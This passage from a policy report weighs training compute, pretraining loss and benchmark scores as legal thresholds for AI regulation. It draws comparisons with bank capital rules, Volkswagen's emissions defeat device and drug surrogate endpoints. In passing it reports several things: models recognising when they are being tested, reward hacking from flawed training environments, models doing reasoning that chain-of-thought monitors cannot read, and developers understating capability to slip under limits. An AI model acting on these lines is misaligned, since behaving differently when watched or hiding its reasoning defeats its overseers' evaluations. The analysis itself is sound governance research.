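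Using both measures also limits the damage from gaming either one. A bank that moves into riskier assets to exploit the leverage ratio will need more capital under the risk-weighted measure, and a bank that understates its risk still has to meet the leverage ratio. But companies adjust to whichever limit is looser. In 2025, US agencies proposed lower leverage requirements for the largest banks' subsidiaries and expected risk-weighted rules to stop the parent companies from paying out much of the freed capital. Money and Banking's *US regulator should raise not lower big bank capital requirements* replied that the parent companies would rearrange their assets to reduce the risk-weighted total until the leverage ratio was again the tighter limit.

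### Laboratory tests and real roads

A regulator can check car emissions much more directly than bank failures, because anyone can compare a car's official fuel consumption with the fuel its driver buys. In 2009 the European Union adopted limits on the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, averaged over each manufacturer's fleet. Compliance depends on a laboratory test before the car goes on sale.

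*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares new cars' CO2 emissions on the road with their emissions in the official laboratory test. In 2001 new cars emitted about 4% more on the road than in the test. By 2016 the gap had reached about 37%, so a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre would typically have emitted about 137 on the road. The test procedure stayed the same, but manufacturers had learned how to get better results from it. For instance, they could fit test cars with favourable tyres or run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range.

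Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, attribute the growth to gaming. Their estimates are higher than those of Díaz and colleagues. According to the Cato Institute's summary of their research, the average gap exceeded 50% for 2014 models, and about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. The missing emission reductions were worth about $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, if a ton of carbon does $40 of harm.

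Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers gained from this gaming on balance. Gaming is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and manufacturers passed on part of the saving through lower prices. In most of their simulations, the lower prices outweighed the harm to buyers of choosing a car with misleading information. The harm from the extra emissions fell on everyone else. A regulator therefore cannot count on customers to expose gaming, and users of a cheap and capable AI model might have as little reason to complain about a distorted safety score.

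Volkswagen cheated outright on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. It installed software in its diesel cars that detected official test conditions, for example from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in ordinary cars and found that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit. The company blamed technical faults and offered a software update. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its next diesel models, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

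The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same pollutant as the laboratory tests, but in conditions that the cars' software did not recognise as a test. More laboratory tests would not have worked, because every one would have triggered the same software. Finding such conditions is harder with AI, because a model such as OpenAI's Astra can often recognise a test without any instruction from its developer, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect one.

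In 2017 the EU began requiring road tests with portable equipment for nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and began replacing its laboratory test for carbon dioxide with a more realistic one. The ICCT, the research group where Díaz and colleagues work, found that among cars registered in Germany in 2018, the gap was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one.

The gap then began to grow again, though sources differ on when. The ICCT's data, from a website where drivers record their fuel purchases, show it growing from 2018. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, used fuel-card records and found that the gap narrowed until 2022 and has widened since.

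Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry devices that record their fuel use, so officials can get data on ordinary driving without relying on volunteers. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the European Commission's first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more on the road than in the official test, and diesel cars 18.1% more.

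Díaz and colleagues analysed device data from about 8 million cars and estimated that the average gap for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Their lower figure for 2021 probably reflects differences in method and in the cars covered. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset adds vehicles registered in 2024 and now covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

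The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that drivers use the battery much more than they do. For example, a car might emit nothing on battery power and 150 grams per kilometre when it burns fuel. If the test assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is 30 grams. If owners drive only 20% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 120 grams, four times the official one, even if the manufacturer manipulated nothing.

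Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. The on-road reduction came from sales of fully electric cars. Among all other new cars, the official average fell by 16% and the estimated on-road average by about 1%. A government that looked only at its proxy, the official average, would have concluded that combustion-engine cars were becoming much cleaner.

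The EU now has excellent data about this failure, but its limits still depend on the official figures. Under EU law, the Commission is to assess a correction to manufacturers' results, starting in 2030, to stop the gap from growing. Díaz and colleagues think it could begin in 2027. Meanwhile, according to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*, national authorities check cars already in use. If they find deviations from the official values or artificial strategies to improve test results, the Commission takes these into account when it calculates a manufacturer's average.

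### Surrogates for survival

Drug regulators often cannot wait to see whether patients live longer, so they accept surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that are supposed to predict how patients will fare, but they can mislead even when they make medical sense.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested that belief. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded well to receive either the drug or a placebo.

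The investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. They reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The surrogate, irregular heartbeats, had improved in every patient who entered this comparison. Irregular heartbeats did indicate a higher risk of death, but suppressing them with these drugs increased that risk.

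A correlation among patients could not have revealed this, because it shows only that people with a better reading tend to do better. To validate a surrogate, researchers need to know whether *changing* it changes the outcome. They collect many randomised trials and take two results from each one, namely how much the treatment improved the surrogate compared with the control group and how much it changed survival. They then fit a line through the results:

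effect on survival = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

Suppose the drugs in three trials raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. If they also extended average survival by one, two and three months, regulators could expect a drug that raised the share by 25 points to add about two and a half months. If survival instead rose by two, zero and two months, the tumour results would be useless for predicting it. Validating a surrogate measure such as tumour shrinkage takes far more trials, and a surrogate that works for one type of drug may fail for another that acts on the body differently.

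An equivalent study of AI would have to compare what happened when different rules or safeguards changed a proxy. If the proxy were training compute, researchers would need cases in which a developer reduced compute because of a limit, and some measure of whether harm fell as a result. Showing that models with more training compute are more dangerous would not be enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some surrogates before researchers have completed this work. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for an unmet medical need if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined the results of those trials in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counting each use of a drug against a particular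 cancer separately.

OncLive reported that, of the 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that had at least five years for follow-up trials, 43% showed a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 22% of the approvals had been withdrawn and that trials for another 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

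Twenty-nine of the 46 had received regular approval, 10 had left the market and 7 were still awaiting results. About 20 had shown a benefit, so at least nine received regular approval although follow-up trials had not shown that patients lived longer or better. The FDA can base regular approval on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour starts growing again. Some of the nine may still help patients, because a trial can be too short to detect longer survival, but in these cases officials have mainly checked one proxy against another.

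Accelerated approval also gave patients with few other treatments the 20 successful drugs years earlier than if the FDA had waited, a benefit these figures leave out. Whether this justifies exposing other patients to drugs with no proven benefit depends on how serious the disease is and how quickly the FDA can correct its mistakes.

The FDA became faster at withdrawing drugs it had given accelerated approval. Among those approved between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR, although the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that Congress had given the agency more authority and a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs whose makers don't meet their commitments. The law, passed in December 2022, also lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.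 This matters because a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might take it off the market.

### What an AI regulator would need

Companies had the most room to game a rule when they produced the measurement themselves and could improve the result cheaply. A bank's total assets appear in its audited accounts, and the bank cannot reduce them much without selling something. But Aikman and colleagues note that US accounting rules let banks offset some derivatives against each other and report smaller totals than banks elsewhere. Default probabilities and laboratory emissions depended far more on choices that companies made out of regulators' sight.

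Training compute is like a bank's total assets if an outsider can confirm the amount, but if only the developer can confirm it, it is like a bank's own estimate of default probability. A developer's own test for dangerous skills resembles that estimate even more closely, because the result depends on how hard the developer's staff try to bring those skills out.

Preventing manipulation would not be enough, since nobody cheated in CAST and the plug-in hybrid figures would be wrong even if every manufacturer had been honest. An AI regulator also needs outcomes to compare with its proxy, and it is worse placed to get them than regulators in the other three fields. Car regulators have data from millions of vehicles, and drug regulators can require trials with a control group. Bank supervisors are the closest comparison, since they had plenty of data before 2007 but could not tell which ratio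 predicted failure until dozens of large banks got into trouble at once.

The incident reports that California and New York require will provide some data on outcomes, but only for harm that a developer notices and recognises as reportable. Most will come from large developers, so they will be of little use for finding out what a size or compute threshold misses. Aikman and colleagues could calculate how many failures each ratio missed only because they had data on banks both above and below the cutoff.

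Checking an AI proxy against capability instead of harm is like checking one cancer surrogate endpoint against another. A strong relationship between compute and skill at finding software flaws would make compute a better trigger for scrutiny, but it would not show that limiting compute reduces successful cyberattacks, which also depend on who has access to the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

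New evidence is useful only to a regulator that can act on it. The EU's AI Office can do so, unlike the American and British testing centres. In that respect it is also better placed than the Commission's car regulators, who can see a gap but cannot yet correct for it. The FDA's power is more useful than the AI Office's because companies must also produce the evidence.

Withdrawal also works better when a developer runs a model only on its own servers. An order to stop can then end most new use within hours, much faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug. A regulator could therefore provisionally accept a weak proxy for such a model and require further evidence. A proxy used to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights needs much stronger validation beforehand, because nobody can undo publication.

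## Measurements of how training compute and pretraining loss track capability

A proxy may be a poor guide to an AI model's risk because it tracks capability poorly or because capability tracks risk poorly. Most of the data that researchers and companies have published since 2024 compare proxies only with capability. These data have weakened the case for using training compute as a proxy, and pretraining loss also has problems.

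### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 on the grounds that compute rises with capability, is easy to quantify, is known before training begins and can be confirmed by an outsider. The link with capability was the part most open to dispute. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that reads 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had found that pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Particular skills improved less smoothly, but for several years the largest training runs did produce the most capable models.

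The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to the thresholds the same year. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds don't account for what developers and users do to improve a model's performance after training. Heim and Koessler could accept much of this and still support the threshold, because they wanted it only as an initial filter. They and Hooker disagreed largely about how soon it would stop being useful.

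Ansari also lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to get around a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model, or use more compute when running the model. A law could deal with the first three by counting the compute that went into the earlier models, but this would not catch the fourth, which adds nothing to training compute.

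### How a fixed threshold ages

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Above 10²⁵? |
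|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | No |

A threshold of 10²⁶ stops covering this capability almost at once. Lowering it to 10²⁵ keeps the capability covered for about 15 more months if efficiency grows sixfold each year (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years), or about 25 months if efficiency only triples. To keep covering the same level of capability at the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by about 14% every month.

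Lowering the threshold that far would create a different problem by catching models much weaker than the one the regulator had in mind. By the third year, about 200 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example could do the training in 12 weeks at full speed. Many companies and universities could manage that, but most would not have the latest methods, so their models would be less capable.

A fixed threshold might still work if the law targeted whichever models are most advanced and developers kept using much more compute to build them. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the second condition has not held.

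### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many were well below that figure. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that several American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶.

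Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Mollick, whom the programmer Willison quotes. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of those released in the following year were still below the 10²⁶ threshold.

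According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to capability in recent years than bigger training runs. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it placed no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total supply of compute may therefore be a better indicator of its prospects than the size of any one run.

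The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said people outside the company had generally overestimated how much compute it used. A regulator who relied on public estimates would have put some Claude models on the wrong side of the threshold. Cloud suppliers or auditors could have had more accurate figures, but only if someone had assigned them to check.

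Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. If he is right, two companies could use the same compute to train models of quite different ability, so any single compute threshold would correspond to different levels of capability at different companies.

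### Compute spent after pretraining

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to interpret. During pretraining, a model learns from every token it predicts. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, which *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats as an upper bound on what the model can learn from each token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right.

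An operation in pretraining is therefore not equivalent to an operation in later training. A law that counts only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler proposed, misses the skills a model gains later. Counting all training compute treats operations with very different effects on capability as equal.

Companies moved towards these later methods while governments were still writing laws about the earlier one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the laws being drafted largely assumed that models would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, already offered another way to increase capability.

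Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's benchmark of how long a task a model can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, although that alone does not prove they caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the trend more carefully by fitting several curves to past scores and comparing how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which it attributed to reasoning models.

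Compute spent while a model is in use can also substitute for training. Suppose a model finds a working way to break into a program in 5% of its attempts. With 60 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Repeated attempts help only where someone can recognise a success, as with a break-in or a computer-checked proof. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The user often decides how many attempts to run after the developer has reported its training compute, so the regulator cannot determine the resulting capability from that report.

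### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss

Pretraining loss avoids one problem with compute, which is that compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. If a developer finds a more efficient algorithm and trains a better predictor with the same compute, the loss falls.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

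Pachocki's main argument is that new abilities have tended to appear as loss fell, including some that nobody was testing for. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that the company had been posing to its models for over a year. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 are useless for comparing today's models, which would all get nearly full marks, but loss has remained informative.

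If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. The probability was about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761, and about 48% for an unreleased OpenAI model from November, which had a loss of 0.732. These differences are small compared with the changes in ability that came with them.

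Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the November model, OpenAI would reach that range between February and March 2027 if the faster rate continues. At the older rate, it would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years. A legislature would probably be too late to set a limit there, which may be one reason to propose a voluntary agreement.

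Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a measure of capability. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, most obviously chain-of-thought reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable.

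That unknown floor affects how strict a limit is. Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test data is 0.6. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 then removes about 24% of the error that a better model could still avoid. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes only about 7%. As models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will go with larger gains in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains.

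Mowshowitz welcomes the data but doubts that falling loss has been shown to cause the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models has been improving at once. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so a regulator could verify that a model's loss was still above 0.70 without knowing what a model at 0.71 could do.

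### Where loss and capability come apart

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, especially for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit when used alone. His most direct evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The table takes its figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 机器之心.

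| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A rule against pretraining losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had focused on pretraining for GPT-4.5 and on reinforcement learning for o3. Loss also failed to track capability across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses of about 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

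Loss tracks capability better over longer periods. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss and a much higher score than any of the 2024 and 2025 models in the table. A limit on loss could therefore separate generations of models, even though loss would often rank models within a generation wrongly. That might be enough for a trigger with a wide margin, but it would not be enough for a limit that developers approach as closely as they can, as companies usually do.

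The AECI has drawbacks too. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the index may overstate Claude's capability relative to OpenAI's models. This matters less for comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, since both came from OpenAI. An overall score can hide differences between skills. GPT-4.5 has a higher AECI score than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was the worse of the two at coding.

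Pretraining loss and capability indices have also begun improving faster at different times. According to Mowshowitz, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although capability indices were accelerating during that period. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but the public capability index did not accelerate nearly as much.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the second mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a worse loss could compensate by reasoning at greater length, which would raise its benchmark scores without changing its loss. If the hypothesis is correct, a regulator comparing a model's score with its loss would need to know how much output the model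 was allowed to produce.

Estimates of acceleration are sensitive to a few models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two trends the company fitted to its internal index. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts one model later, growth rises to 67.4 points a year. A regulator predicting when models would reach a limit would get very different dates from nearly the same data.

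### Different scales and cheap ways to look worse

Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves, because the two companies use different data and units. Comparing the losses directly would make Anthropic's first model look far better than OpenAI's latest.

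Even on identical text, the way a model cuts words into tokens changes its average. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 letters and spaces):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total loss | 200 | 190 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Model B looks worse per token but predicts the whole passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the effect of the tokens:

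bits per byte = total loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested this unit when his company published its own score. Developers would still need a shared test set, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code well. They would also have to keep the test out of everyone's training data. Mowshowitz reports a concern that even OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

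A common test would also have to be hard for companies to score badly on deliberately. Under a limit on loss, a developer gains by making its base model look weaker than it is. Kaplan argues that the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. 机器之心 gives three examples of how: a developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift away from the format the model learned. Each would raise the measured loss with little or no effect on the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so nobody outside the company would notice.

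Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to manipulate in this direction, because a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the one it had. That argument is fair for models on public sale but less convincing for internal models, because understating their capability would not lose the company any customers. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 scores 186.3 on the AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. An auditor with access to the company would have to confirm such a score.

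### From capability to risk

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining loss could increase risk by pushing developers toward a more dangerous way of training. If they could not lower their loss, they would probably take smaller base models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning. They might also move next-token prediction into that later stage, where a limit on pretraining would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with a reward for success), and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents.

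Kaplan offers preliminary support from a comparison of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour.

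Even a real improvement of this size would not make Fable 5.2 the safest of the four. Its score is about 16% lower than Haiku's. If the score were proportional to how often a model misbehaves, Fable 5.2, the larger model, would be riskier overall once its average misstep did about 20% more damage than Haiku's. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could easily exceed that.

Loss may be more directly connected to the danger that models become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control what its chain of thought revealed better than earlier models. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and on balance is more worried about unrestricted reinforcement learning.

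The better proxy therefore depends partly on the danger a regulator is concerned about. A test of the finished model is more relevant than loss for skill at breaking into computers, but loss could give an earlier warning than a capability score for reasoning that monitors cannot see. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has published data linking a given value of either measure to a specific probability of harm.

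## Tests of whether benchmark scores can support a legal threshold

A benchmark tests the finished model, so its score reflects training done after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure. A law could state a benchmark threshold in one sentence, for example by requiring further examination of any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. To apply that rule, someone has to choose the tasks, decide which tools the model gets, run the model and score its attempts. These choices affect which models need further examination, and the developer usually knows more about the choices than the regulator does.

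### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the skill it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks establish this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their questions from data that was easy to obtain. For instance, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

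These percentages are approximate because reviewers did not always agree. When pairs of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An official choosing a benchmark for a law would face the same disagreements and have less training than the reviewers.

The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, but the tests that governments now use for dangerous skills have gaps too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the network has no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A high score therefore shows that a model can attack a weakly defended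 network it has already entered, but not how well it would do against a well-defended one.

AISI has a second simulation, Cooling Tower, based on industrial equipment. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A law with a 50% cut-off would cover this model if it used only The Last Ones, but not if it averaged the two simulations, because the average is 45%. If the regulator consulted a developer about which tasks to use, the developer could recommend those its next model does worst on.

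### Safety scores that measure something else

A regulator might prefer to test safety directly, for instance by requiring a minimum score on a benchmark of good behaviour. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed why this can go wrong in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that differed most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

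Scores on safety benchmarks often correlated with general capability. On MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was in effect another capability test. A developer could raise its score by training a larger model without doing any safety work.

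Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader study with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later set aside as too easy or too sensitive to formatting. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of dangerous requests, often ranked the models quite differently. A law that required a low level of bias would therefore need to name the test, because a developer allowed to choose could pick one on which its model scored well.

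BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models, may be a poor choice for a legal threshold. One of its questions asks which of two gym-goers, Maria or John, is strong, and the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks.

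They also found that models that scored well at refusing dangerous requests tended to score badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. A pass mark for refusal alone would reward a model for refusing too much, so a regulator would have to set pass marks for both kinds of test.

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad tests, because a word like "bias" can cover several things. Their benchmarks also involved only a single exchange with the model, so the results provide little evidence about long hacking tests. If a law uses a threshold to find models with dangerous skills, a score that tracks capability is not defective for that reason.

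### Setting up and running the test

The regulator next has to decide how much computing the model may use during a test. AISI limits each of its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, though it acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. On The Last Ones it allows 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. If a law set a low limit, the test could miss a model that becomes dangerous when a well-funded attacker spends more, and no limit would be high enough to show the most a model can do.

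Scores also depend on the prompt and on which challenges are run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, describes CVE-Bench, a test in which a model attacks web applications. OpenAI gave the model only a general description of its task and withheld the applications' source code. A description of each flaw would have made the test easier. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. A model that solved 17 of the 34 would score 50%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 43% to 58%.

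Even the way questions are presented can change a ranking. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On four benchmarks that required a free-form answer to match a key exactly, the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. On the ten other shared benchmarks, the correlation was 0.74. Both figures are rough because the two studies had only three models in common. Still, a regulator who let the developer choose the prompt would give the developer some control over the result.

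The developer also supplies the model. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, half as many as a later version with the same name. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a task usually fails it. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often, but the biosecurity group SecureBio had trouble interpreting one of its tests because the model refused so much. Testing the public version helps the regulator judge ordinary use, but to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, the regulator needs a version without safeguards and someone who can tell whether the company has removed them.

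### Turning attempts into a score

A model that succeeds at a task once in ten attempts can be scored as having solved it or as having a 10% success rate. The system card for GPT-5.5 includes results scored both ways.

| Test of GPT-5.5 | Counting any success | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | 90.5% (within five attempts) | 66.7% |
| CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular | 64% (7 of 11 challenges) | 26% |
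| The Last Ones | Solved | 10% (1 of 10 attempts) |

On CyScenarioBench, a law with a 50% cut-off would cover GPT-5.5 under the first method but not the second. Either method can be reasonable. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, but the average is more relevant if each failure risks alerting the victim. A regulator has to understand how such attacks work to choose between the methods.

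OpenAI's own network simulations count as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with only a 5% chance of success in each trial would pass more often than not:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Such results can be erratic. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 simulations, but GPT-5.4 passed 11, one fewer than the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

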